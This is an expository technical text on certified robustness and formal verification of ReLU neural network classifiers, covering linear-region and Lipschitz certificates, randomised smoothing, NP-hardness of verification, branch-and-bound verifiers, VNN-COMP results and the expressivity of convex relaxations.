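A classifier is locally robust at x, or ε-robust, if it assigns the same class to every input within distance ε of x. The robust radius is the distance from x to the nearest input that the classifier assigns to another class. If the classifier is correct at x and the robust radius is small, the inputs just beyond that radius that it assigns to another class are adversarial examples. A certified radius, as in *MACER* (2020), is a proven lower bound on the robust radius, so it can be much smaller than the robust radius but never larger.

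Distance here usually means either the Euclidean norm or the maximum norm, which is the largest change to any single entry. With a maximum-norm radius of 2/255, an attacker can change every pixel value by up to 2/255.

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out that robustness and certifiability are independent. A linear classifier is easy to certify even if its decision boundary is dangerously close to the input, and a network may resist every known attack even though nobody can prove that it is robust. They also stress that a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a network is confidently wrong at x, the certificate guarantees the same wrong answer throughout the neighbourhood. Benchmarks therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs classified correctly with a certified radius of at least ε.

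### The certificate inside one linear region

Piecewise linearity gives every ReLU network a simple certificate, which Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018) derive in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*. Let w be the predicted class at x, and let f(z) = Vz + a in the linear region around x. Moving by δ inside the region changes the logit gap to class j by (v_w − vⱼ)·δ. By Hölder's inequality, the size of this change is at most ‖v_w − vⱼ‖* times the length of δ, where ‖·‖* is the dual of the norm that measures δ. The dual of the Euclidean norm is the Euclidean norm itself, and the dual of the maximum norm is the sum of absolute values. To close the gap, δ must therefore have a length of at least

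(f_w(x) − fⱼ(x)) / ‖v_w − vⱼ‖*.

Let D be the smallest of these distances over all competing classes. The affine formula holds only while no unit switches on or off. The input to each unit's ReLU is also affine in the region, so the distance at which the unit would switch is the absolute value of that input divided by the dual norm of its gradient. Let B be the smallest switching distance over all units, which is the distance from x to the edge of the region.

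The smaller of D and B is a certified radius, because the formula is valid within distance B and predicts no change of class within distance D. If D is smaller, the nearest tie the formula predicts lies inside the region, so the tie is real and D is the exact robust radius.

The hexagon classifier from the section on bounded regions shows both cases. Its logit gap is

f(x, y) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(y) − ReLU(−x − y),

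and its units switch on the lines x = 0, y = 0 and x + y = 0. At (0.3, 0.5) the gap is 0.2 and its gradient is (−1, −1), which has length √2, so D = 0.2/√2 ≈ 0.141. The nearest switching line is 0.3 away, so 0.141 is exact, and the nearest tie is at (0.4, 0.6). In the maximum norm, the dual norm of the gradient is 2 and the radius is 0.1.

At (0.3, −0.1) only the first unit is on. The gap is 0.7 with gradient (−1, 0), so D = 0.7. The line y = 0 is only 0.1 away, which limits the certified radius to 0.1. Using D alone would certify too large a radius, because the gap falls faster in some directions beyond that line, and the true decision boundary is 0.566 away, at (0.7, 0.3).

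Distances inside one region are easy to compute. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the number of regions and how their pieces of the decision boundary fit together. *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (2019) extends the certificate by continuing into neighbouring regions, a first step towards the search-based proofs in the next section.

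### Training for larger regions

In a normally trained network, the regions around the data are so small that B makes the certificate nearly worthless. Croce and colleagues therefore added a penalty for each training image to the usual loss:

max(0, 1 − B/γ_B) + max(0, 1 − D/γ_D).

Here D is the distance to the boundary of the correct class, and is negative if the image is misclassified. The penalty is zero once the image is at least γ_B from the edge of its region and γ_D from the decision boundary. In practice, the penalty averages over several of the nearest hyperplanes, so that each training step moves more of them.

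Both terms matter. For a network with ten hidden layers trained on Fashion MNIST, the average certified radius was 0.68 with the full penalty and 0.13 without the region term. These radii come from a convex relaxation, which gives slightly better bounds than a single region. The average distance at which an attack succeeded was almost the same, 1.18 with the region term and 1.15 without it, so the term mainly made robustness easier to prove.

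The next table shows this for a small convolutional network on MNIST, where each pixel value can change by up to 0.1. The third column gives the share of images that the network misclassified or for which an adversarial example was found. The last column gives the share with no proof of robustness, even from a relaxation and a search-based solver.

| Training | Test error | Known failures | Not certified |
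|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.91% | 74.0% | 100% |
| Adversarial | 0.82% | 3.0% | 100% |
| Region and margin penalty | 1.65% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Penalty and adversarial | 1.19% | 3.6% | 3.6% |

Training on adversarial examples gave the lowest rate of known failures, but the certifiers couldn't prove any image robust. With the penalty, they could determine whether each image was robust.

The penalty also made some robust radii exactly computable. With a single hidden layer of 1,024 units trained on German traffic signs, D was the smaller distance for 12,596 of 12,630 test images (99.7%), compared with about 1% after ordinary training. These exact values provided a check on a standard attack that looks for the nearest adversarial example. For 2,330 images, the example the attack found was at least 10% farther away than the nearest one, so robustness estimates based only on attacks can be too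 optimistic. On MNIST, however, the exact radius was available for only 0.2% of images with the same architecture, and for none with the convolutional network.

### Lipschitz bounds and random noise

These results are now mostly of historical interest. For Euclidean distances, *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names Lipschitz networks and randomised smoothing as the leading methods.

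A Lipschitz certificate replaces the slope in one region with a bound that holds everywhere. If moving the input by a distance r never moves the vector of logits by more than Lr, the gap between any two logits can't change by more than √2·Lr. The smallest gap between the top logit and any other, divided by √2·L, is therefore a certified radius. Given L, computing this radius takes one pass through the network. Multiplying the largest stretch factors of all the layers gives a valid L, but it is usually too large for the radius to be useful. Researchers therefore build networks whose layers never stretch distances, typically with orthogonal weight matrices, so that L = 1. Brau and colleagues compare such a network with an ordinary one around a CIFAR-10 image. The ordinary network had a gap of 10.2, which vanished within a distance of about 0.07. The constrained network's gap fell much more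 slowly, and its certified radius was 0.24.

Randomised smoothing certifies a different classifier built on top of the network. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two most common classes, the vote's outcome cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

(σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

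where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, this is 0.64. The formula holds for any base classifier, including transformers. The reason is that Φ⁻¹ of a class's vote share can't change faster than 1/σ per unit of distance, so smoothing is another way to enforce a Lipschitz bound. Since p₁ and p₂ have to be estimated from samples, the certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

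The table gives recent certified accuracies for Lipschitz networks, from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), and for smoothing, from *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025). This smoothing method uses a diffusion model to remove the noise before classifying.

| Data set | Euclidean radius | LipNeXt | Denoised smoothing |
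|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 81.7% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | – | 69.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 68.6% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 55.8% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | – | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | – | 46.6% |
| ImageNet | 0.14 | 41.2% | – |
| ImageNet | 1 | 22.4% | 64% |
| ImageNet | 3 | – | 29% |

These radii are small. A distance of 0.14, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by about 0.0025. Smoothing is clearly ahead on ImageNet, but its figures there come from only 100 images, so the 64% could easily be off by nine points. Smoothing also used 10,000 noisy copies of each image, and each certificate had up to a 0.1% chance of error. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a nearly tenfold speed-up from replacing much of the sampling with a formula.

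In the maximum norm, ReLU networks trained with convex relaxations are still competitive at small radii. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports the best certified accuracies so far for such networks, but its gains on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet average only 0.37 percentage points. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a Lipschitz network does better, and *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) also treats Lipschitz methods as the state of the art in that setting.

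A certificate can be wrong if the program that computes it makes an error. The usual method for finding a layer's largest stretch factor approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found another error in a published Lipschitz certifier, which certified any input whose logits were all equal, at any radius, although the correct radius at a tie is zero. An attacker who knows the weights can find such inputs by gradient descent.

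### The same certificates far away

Even a correct certifier issues large certificates for meaningless inputs. This follows from the linear-region certificate and Hein and colleagues' proof that every ray from the origin eventually enters one outer region and stays there.

Along a ray αx in that region, the input to each unit's ReLU is α(u·x) + c, where the gradient u and the offset c are fixed. The unit's switching boundary is therefore |α(u·x) + c|/‖u‖* away, which grows in proportion to α. (A unit with zero gradient can't switch and has no boundary.) The logit gaps are αmⱼ + δⱼ, as in the proof that confidence tends to 1, while their gradients v_w − vⱼ don't change. So D and B both grow linearly, and for large α the certified radius is approximately αρ, where ρ is the smallest of

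|u·x| / ‖u‖* over all units, and mⱼ / ‖v_w − vⱼ‖* over all competing classes.

For almost every x, ρ is positive, because it can be zero only on finitely many hyperplanes. In the Euclidean norm, ρ/‖x‖ is the sine of the smallest angle between the ray and any of these hyperplanes, so the certified radius approaches a fixed fraction of the input's distance from the origin.

The hexagon classifier shows how quickly this happens along the ray through (0.3, 0.5).

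| Scale α | Predicted class | Confidence | Certified radius | Robust radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 0.550 | 0.141 | 0.141 |
| 1.3 | Second | 0.510 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| 10 | Second | 0.999 | 3 | 5 |
| 100 | Second | 1.000 | 30 | 57.5 |
| 1,000 | Second | 1.000 | 300 | 582 |

Even the centre of the hexagon has a robust radius of only 0.707. If the training data lie in and around the hexagon, the inputs least like the data have the largest certificates. On this ray, a rule that requires a certified radius of at least 0.1 abstains near the centre of the hexagon, where the switching lines meet, and near the decision boundary. It accepts every input from a scale of about 1.43 onwards.

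These certificates are all valid. A certified radius r at an input proves that the network assigns no other class within distance r. This is hard to achieve near the data, where images of other classes are close by, but easy far away, where the nearest input of another class may be back near the data. The certificate proves that the prediction is stable, but not that the network should have made a prediction for that input at all. Certified accuracy can't reveal certified predictions on inputs the network shouldn't classify, because it only counts ordinary test inputs.

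This limits the use of the radius as a measure of trust. *RAT* (2025) finds that, on many benchmarks, the robust radius identifies misclassified inputs better than other common confidence measures. This result makes sense for inputs that resemble the training data, because errors tend to lie close to the decision boundary. But along a ray away from the data, the radius eventually becomes as misleading as softmax confidence. As with confidence, the problem matters most for inputs with no upper limit, such as dates.

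Lipschitz-certified radii also grow along the ray, because each is a growing logit gap divided by a constant. For a network with L = 1, the radius is the smallest logit gap divided by √2. An ordinary softmax confidence of 99.9% requires a gap of at least 6.9, which gives a certified radius of at least 4.9, far larger than the radii in the benchmarks above.

Smoothing behaves differently because the number of samples limits the radius it can certify. Far along a ray, the network assigns practically all noisy copies of an input to the same class. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) gives a certified radius of σΦ⁻¹(0.001^(1/n)) when all n copies agree and the allowed chance of error is 0.001. This is 3.20σ for 10,000 copies and 3.81σ for 100,000. A meaningless input far from the data therefore gets the largest radius the method can certify for a given number of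 copies.

Lowering confidence far from the data doesn't necessarily make predictions there less stable. If we subtract 0.01 from the logit gap of the tent network in the first section, the network predicts the second class at x = −100 with a confidence of only 0.5025. The linear-region certificate there is still 99, because the nearest point where a unit switches is x = −1. The Lipschitz certificate is 0.001, because the gap is 0.01 and its steepest slope is 10. Both are correct lower bounds on the robust radius, which is 99.001. Remedies that keep logit gaps small far from the data also keep Lipschitz certificates small there, so the abstention rule would reject this input if it used the Lipschitz certificate but accept it if it used the linear-region certificate.

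An explicit class for abstaining can fail in the same way. Brau and colleagues describe GloRo, a training method that adds a class whose logit is the second-highest ordinary logit plus √2·Lε. The network predicts this class exactly when the Lipschitz certificate is smaller than ε, so it abstains on inputs near a decision boundary. Far along a ray it does not abstain, because the gap between the two highest ordinary logits grows without limit. PreLoad, from the previous section, adds a class whose logit grows quadratically and is the highest far away along almost every ray. Stability is useful there, because a small change to a meaningless input can't turn a rejection into a confident prediction.

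## Why exact verification is hard, and how verifiers cope

A network that fails a robustness certificate may still be robust, because the certified radius can be much smaller than the true one. Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves the property or returns an input that violates it.

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) defines a verification query by a network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of undesired outputs, with both sets usually described by linear conditions. The verifier must determine whether some x in X has f(x) in Y. If the goal is to check that an image keeps its class when each pixel value changes by at most 2/255, X is a box around the image, and Y contains the outputs in which some other class scores at least as high as the original class. This check can be split into one query per competing class.

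Queries can also cover large parts of the input space. The ACAS Xu networks produce turning advice for aircraft to avoid collisions, and ten safety properties constrain that advice over ranges of the five inputs. These networks are a standard benchmark in VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for verifiers. The latest results appear in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

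For a fixed activation pattern, the network is a single affine function Vx + a, so the conditions on the input, the on/off state of each unit and the output are all linear inequalities in x. Finding a point that satisfies them is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. Any such point is a counterexample, and the property holds if no pattern has one. But an ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs and therefore about 2 × 10⁹⁰ conceivable patterns, which is too many to check one by one.

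### Why a fast general method is unlikely

Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means a short hint is enough to confirm that a counterexample exists, and a fast algorithm for verification would give fast algorithms for thousands of other problems believed to have none.

The hint that lets us quickly check that a counterexample exists is its activation pattern, meaning which ReLUs are active. Fixing that pattern leaves one linear program to solve. Using the counterexample itself as the hint is less straightforward because, as Sälzer and Lange (2021) point out in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, guessing real numbers doesn't work without a limit on how many digits they need.

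To show hardness, we can turn a logical formula into a network. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives a compact way to do this. The formula has m clauses, each of which requires at least one of three literals to be true, where a literal is a variable or its negation. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. A literal's value ℓ is xᵢ for a variable and 1 − xᵢ for its negation. Each clause adds four ReLUs to a single hidden layer and contributes

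⅔·[ReLU(ℓ₁ − ½) + ReLU(ℓ₂ − ½) + ReLU(ℓ₃ − ½)] − ReLU((ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + ℓ₃ − 1)/3)

to the output. If every input is 0 or 1 and t of the three literals are true, the first part equals t/3. The second part subtracts (t − 1)/3 when t is at least 1, and nothing when t is 0. A true clause therefore contributes exactly ⅓ and a false one contributes 0.

Soltanalian proves that rounding each input strictly between 0 and 1 to 0 or 1 never lowers the output. The output therefore reaches m/3 somewhere in the cube exactly when some assignment makes the whole formula true. A fast verifier could decide, for every formula, whether such an assignment exists.

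Sälzer and Lange showed that verification is NP-hard even for networks with one layer and simple conditions on input and output. Their expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), extends this to networks that contain only ReLUs. A shorter construction uses a graph. Each vertex i has an input xᵢ between 0 and 1, and the network adds up |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all edges, using two ReLUs per edge. The network's maximum output is the largest number of edges that can run between two groups of vertices when every vertex is placed in one group or the other, which is also NP-hard to find. Soltanalian notes that this construction is closely related to ones by Froese, Grillo and Skutella.

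Exact verification is easier when the network has few inputs. With d inputs and one hidden layer of n units, the number of regions is at most of order nᵈ, so we can solve one linear program per region. For two inputs and 24 units, that is at most 301 programs. Froese, Grillo, Hertrich and Stargalla proved in 2025 that the problem is W[1]-hard in d even with one hidden layer. Unless a standard conjecture fails, this means no algorithm's running time has an exponent in n that stays fixed as d grows.

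Soltanalian shows that verification can stay hard even after Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) is added to every weight and bias. The hardness therefore doesn't depend on exact coincidences among the weights, as the right-hand side of the tent network does. Unless all NP problems have fast randomised algorithms, no complete verifier can have a running time that, averaged over this noise, is polynomial for every original network.

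The proof uses formulas that are either satisfiable or have at most 90% of their clauses true under any assignment, and telling these two cases apart is NP-hard. The network's maximum is m/3 in the first case and at most 0.3m in the second, so a threshold halfway between these values is about 0.0167m from each. On average, the noise moves the output by at most about 0.009m anywhere in the cube, and the chance that it changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8). Since the margin and the noise both grow in proportion to m, larger formulas are no more sensitive to the noise. The theorem is about worst-case networks, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

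### Switches as zero-one variables

Instead of listing patterns, we can hand the whole query to a solver for mixed-integer programs. Take a unit with input z and output h, and suppose we know that z lies between l and u on the set X. If l is at least zero, the unit is always on and h = z. If u is at most zero, it is always off and h = 0. In both cases the unit is stable. If l is negative and u positive, we treat the unit as unstable and give it a variable s that must be 0 or 1, with the conditions

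h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ us and h ≤ z − l(1 − s).

When s = 1, the second and fourth conditions force h = z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0. When s = 0, the first and third conditions force h = 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. The conditions therefore describe the ReLU exactly. Only unstable units need a zero-one variable.

Solvers usually begin by letting s take any value between 0 and 1. The pair (z, h) can then lie anywhere in the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), so the linear program may overestimate the range of outputs the network can produce. Narrower bounds on z make the triangle smaller. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won VNN-COMP in 2025 and 2026, still uses the mixed-integer encoding for smaller networks but relies on its own search for larger ones.

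### Branch and bound by hand

This search is called branch and bound, and most complete verifiers use some version of it. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, write it as a loop over subproblems, starting with the original query:

1. Compute a bound on the output that holds for every input in the subproblem.
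2. If the bound proves the property there, discard the subproblem.
3. Otherwise, run the real network on the input that looked worst under the relaxation. If it violates the property, stop and report it.
4. If it doesn't, choose an unstable unit and split the subproblem in two, with the unit on in one half and off in the other.

If no subproblems remain, the property holds. The search always ends, because each split settles at least one unit, and once all units are settled the network is affine and a linear program gives the exact answer.

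A two-unit network from Swisa and Katz (2025), *Learning to Split*, is small enough to verify by hand:

f(x₁, x₂) = −ReLU(2x₁) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 1.

We want to know whether the output f can reach 0.4. The first unit's input ranges from −2 to 2 and the second's from −2 to 1, so both units are unstable. Their outputs are at most 2 and 1, so f lies between −2 and 1. The triangle relaxation lowers the upper bound to ⅔, which is still too high to rule out 0.4. The relaxation reaches ⅔ at (0, 0), but the real network returns 0 there, so that point is not a counterexample and we have to split.

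Suppose we split the second unit. If it is off, the output is −ReLU(2x₁), which is never positive, so we don't need to split the first unit in this case. If it is on, x₁ is at least x₂ and therefore at least 0, so the first unit is on too. The output is then −2x₁ + x₁ − x₂ = −x₁ − x₂, which is never positive either. We can therefore prove with two subproblems that the output never reaches 0.4.

Splitting the first unit first produces three cases. If the first unit is off, x₁ is at most 0, the second unit is also off, and the output is 0. If it is on, the relaxation only lowers the bound to 0.5, so we still have to split the second unit. But the better choice depends on the query. Swisa and Katz ask whether the output can fall to −0.5, and they recommend starting with the first unit because the output is 0 when that unit is off, so the verifier can discard that case immediately.

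### The cost depends on the unstable units

If k units are unstable on the queried set, the search has at most 2ᵏ final subproblems, however many regions the network has elsewhere. The sawtooth function T₂₀ has more than a million sloping pieces, but on an interval inside one piece every unit of its network is stable, so the verifier doesn't need to split any units.

Small input sets help because they tend to leave fewer units unstable. In the two-unit network, let each input vary by up to r around the point (0.6, 0.2). The units' inputs are then 1.2 ± 2r and 0.4 ± 2r. For r up to 0.2, both units stay on and the network is affine over the whole set. Between 0.2 and 0.6 one unit is unstable, and beyond 0.6 both are. Far along a ray from the data, where the switching boundaries are distant, a fixed-size neighbourhood often leaves no units unstable.

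The cost also depends on how a network computes its function, not just on the function itself. Suppose a unit's input z always lies between 1 and 3, so the unit is stable and returns z. We can replace it with

ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) + 2,

which also equals z but contains two unstable units. ReluSplitter, a tool that produces harder test cases, likewise rewrites networks so that stable units become unstable while the function stays the same. Counting the function's linear pieces would not reveal the difference.

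Verifiers also have to treat a unit as unstable when their bounds are too loose to prove it stable. Training can help by moving the switching boundaries away from the data. The 2018 penalty of Croce and colleagues, described in the previous section, did this and made robustness much easier to prove.

More recent experiments show that certified training doesn't remove the difficulty. Ladner and colleagues describe tests of six convolutional networks trained for certified robustness. α,β-CROWN was run on 10,000 images per network with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and 2,994 of the 60,000 queries timed out. It timed out on 14.3% of queries for a wide CIFAR-10 network trained for changes of up to 2/255, but on only 1.3% for the same architecture trained for 8/255, even though the queried boxes were four times as wide in every direction. Training against larger changes probably leaves fewer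 unstable units, but Ladner and colleagues don't count them. The network trained for 8/255 also had lower ordinary accuracy, 57.7% compared with 85.4%.

### Better splits and tighter bounds

A poor choice of splits can make the search tree exponentially larger. Splitting the unit with the widest input range can be a poor choice, as Li and colleagues show with an example. One unit's input ranges from −2 to 18 and another's from −4 to 4, and both have the same effect on the output. At the point where the relaxation produces a false violation, the wide unit's input is 8 and the narrow unit's is 0. The upper edge of the triangle exceeds the true ReLU value by 1 for the wide unit and by 2 for the narrow one, so splitting the narrow unit removes the larger error.

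Other methods spend more effort on each choice or learn from earlier searches. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, test several splits two levels deep near the top of the tree before choosing one, and report solving up to 57% more queries. Swisa and Katz train a reinforcement-learning agent to choose splits for ACAS Xu, which cut the average time by 6% to 56%, depending on the comparison. Elsaleh and colleagues record combinations of on/off states that a search has ruled out. Later queries on a subset of the same inputs can reuse these combinations because they remain impossible there, which gives speed-ups of up to 1.9 times.

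*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) improves the bounds instead. Fast verifiers usually compute the bounds inside the network once and keep them, because recomputing them after every split would take too long. In the two-unit example, such a verifier would still use the range −2 to 2 for the first unit after switching the second one on. But the split adds the condition x₂ ≤ x₁, and x₂ is at least 0, so x₁ must also be at least 0. Clip-and-Verify uses conditions like this to shrink the input box, in this case by raising the lower limit of x₁ from −1 to 0. It then re-evaluates its stored linear bounds on the smaller box. The first unit's range becomes 0 to 2, so the unit is stable and needs no split.

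For a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 units, this update takes 0.3 seconds per subproblem, compared with 10 seconds for a full recomputation. A second variant tightens each unit's bounds directly from the conditions, without first reducing the conditions to a box. It was more than 880 times faster than a general linear-programming solver, with similar accuracy. Clip-and-Verify reduced the number of subproblems by up to 96%. It was part of the version of α,β-CROWN that won in 2025.

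### What the tools can solve

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition with eight teams and 16 benchmarks in its main track. In 2026, 13 tools competed on 24 main-track benchmarks with 3,373 queries. Typical time limits ranged from 20 seconds to a few minutes per query.

α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 queries (93.8%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 (92.1%). Its developers wrote it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. PyRAT solved 79.4% and NeuralSAT 78.2%. A third of the queries came from one benchmark, safeNLP, whose networks have a single hidden layer of 128 units. Without it, α,β-CROWN's share is 90.9%.

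The table compares α,β-CROWN with SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and then bounds the network without any splitting.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Queries | Proved by SuperSimple | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Counterexamples from α,β-CROWN | Unsolved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 161 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 13,000 | 186 | 54 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
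| ReluSplitter | 13,000–625,000 | 120 | 28 | 96 | 24 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 0 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 0 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Certified training | – | 60 | 0 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| VGG16 (ImageNet) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The two tools differ in more than splitting, since SuperSimple also ran without a GPU. The zeros for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet are partly because the benchmarks' creators removed queries that a simple bound could prove. On ACAS Xu, verification originally took from seconds to days, and some queries never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 queries within a limit of about two minutes per query.

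Parameter count is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, but α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its queries, some of which allow only a single pixel to change. On the much smaller certified-training networks, 22 of 60 queries went unsolved. Their creators chose 36 of those 60 queries because α,β-CROWN had taken more than 100 seconds or timed out on them, so the unsolved share is a poor estimate of the failure rate on ordinary images.

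A reported proof can also be wrong. The organisers deduct 150 points for an incorrect answer and award 10 for a correct one. They counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, and one for α,β-CROWN. It is easy to expose a false counterexample by running the network on it, but exposing a false proof requires finding a real counterexample. On a benchmark of small vision transformers, a tool named ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. The benchmark's creators had removed nearly all queries with easily found counterexamples, so a mistake by ACT would probably go unnoticed. The organisers eventually want to require verifiers to output proofs that others can check.

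Rounding creates a further problem. Many verifiers treat the network as if it computed with exact real numbers, but the deployed network uses floating point, so the results can differ for inputs very close to a decision boundary. In 2026 the organisers evaluated every reported counterexample with one fixed software version. This makes the verdicts reproducible, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases could still turn out differently on another implementation.

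## Which functions convex relaxations can certify

A complete verifier is fastest when a quickly computed bound settles the query before any splitting. The tightness of that bound, like the search time, depends on the network and not just on the function it computes. Expressivity can therefore also mean whether any network that represents a function gets tight bounds from a given method. A function may be easy to represent even though every network that represents it gets loose bounds from that method.

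Most bounds that take little compute come from convex relaxations, which replace the set of possible outputs of a ReLU layer with a convex set that contains it. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, call a relaxation's analysis of a network precise if its bounds equal the network's true minimum and maximum on every box of inputs. They ask which CPWL functions can be represented by at least one network that the relaxation analyses precisely.

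### Three ways to relax a layer

Interval bound propagation (IBP) keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each unit. If the entries of a vector v lie between l and u, let c = (l + u)/2 be the centre and r = (u − l)/2 the radius. Then

Wc + b − |W|r ≤ Wv + b ≤ Wc + b + |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU whose input lies between l and u has an output between ReLU(l) and ReLU(u).

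The triangle relaxation from the previous section is exact except at unstable units. If such a unit's input z lies between l and u, the relaxation allows any output h with

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The triangle relaxation is the tightest convex set for a single ReLU on its own, and a linear program finds the resulting output range. DeepPoly, also known as CROWN, is a faster version that keeps only one of the two lower edges. It uses h ≥ z if u is larger than |l|, and h ≥ 0 otherwise.

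A multi-neuron relaxation takes the joint convex hull of the inputs and outputs of several ReLUs in a layer. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) also allows the hull to include the inputs of units whose outputs are left out.

The three differ on the network y + ReLU(x − y), which computes max(x, y). If x and y each range from 0 to 1, the network's true maximum is 1.

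| Relaxation | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| IBP | 2 |
| Triangle | 1.5 |
| Convex hull of x, y and the ReLU's output | 1 |

IBP bounds each of the two terms by 1 and adds the bounds to get 2. The sum could be 2 only if y were 1 in the first term and 0 in the second.

The triangle relaxation uses the same value of y in both places. It gives h ≤ (x − y + 1)/2, so the output is at most (x + y + 1)/2, which is 1.5 at x = y = 1. The ReLU's true output there is 0, but the triangle allows ½, the average of the ReLU's outputs for the inputs −1 and 1. Those inputs occur only at (0, 1) and (1, 0), whose midpoint is (½, ½). The triangle's bound on h is the same at (½, ½) and (1, 1) because it depends only on x − y.

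The joint hull lowers the bound on y + h to 1 because it adds the constraint h ≤ 1 − y. The point (1, 1) is a corner of the square, so it isn't an average of other points there, and the hull allows only h = 0 at that point. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) also tightens the triangle relaxation without combining several neurons.

IBP can be loose even where no ReLU switches. For x between 99 and 101, the slopes of 10, −20 and 10 in the one-layer tent network cancel, so the gap is exactly 0. IBP adds their absolute values, so it bounds the gap only between −40 and 40, while the triangle relaxation gives exactly 0. IBP also gives exactly 0 for the tent network with two hidden layers, because that network's last unit is off.

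### Almost exact interval analysis is always possible

Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) proved a universal approximation theorem for IBP in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*. For any continuous function f on a closed and bounded set and any δ > 0, there is a ReLU network that approximates f and whose IBP lower and upper bounds on every box in the set are within δ of the minimum and maximum of f on that box.

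The construction cuts the range of f into horizontal slices of height δ/2. For each slice, a subnetwork returns roughly 0 where f is below the slice and 1 where f is above it. The subnetwork is a sum of flat-topped bumps, clipped at 1, so IBP's bounds on its output always stay between 0 and 1. If f stays clearly above or below a slice on the whole box, IBP computes exactly 1 or 0. IBP's result can be inexact for at most two slices near the minimum of f and two near the maximum, so each bound is off by at most δ.

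The paper's example is f(x) = 3x − x³ with five slices and δ = 1.6. Between −1 and 1 the function ranges from −2 to 2, and IBP returns −2 to 1.2. (The upper bound can be below the true maximum of f because the network only approximates f.)

The theorem puts no limit on how large the network must be. The bumps sit on boxes of a grid, and with 784 pixels and only three grid points per side, there are 6⁷⁸⁴ boxes, a number with 611 digits. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) extends the theorem to a broad class of activation functions called squashable functions.

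### Exact interval analysis fails for three points

In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) consider the points −2, 0 and 2 on a line, with 0 in the positive class and the other two in the negative class. The function 1 − |x| classifies all three correctly and is robust at each of them for every radius below 1. A ReLU network can compute this function, but there is no ReLU network for which IBP can prove robustness at all three points for every radius below 1.

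If such a network existed, its output would be positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so it would be 0 at −1 and 1. Suppose its last step adds two terms, g and h, and g has different values at the two ends. The average of g's two end values and the average of h's add up to 0. Both terms are continuous, so each takes its average value somewhere strictly between −1 and 1. IBP treats the terms as if they varied independently, so its bounds already include 0 on an interval slightly smaller than [−1, 1], and the proof of robustness fails on that interval. If g has the same value at both ends, the argument applies instead to the earlier layers that compute g and h.

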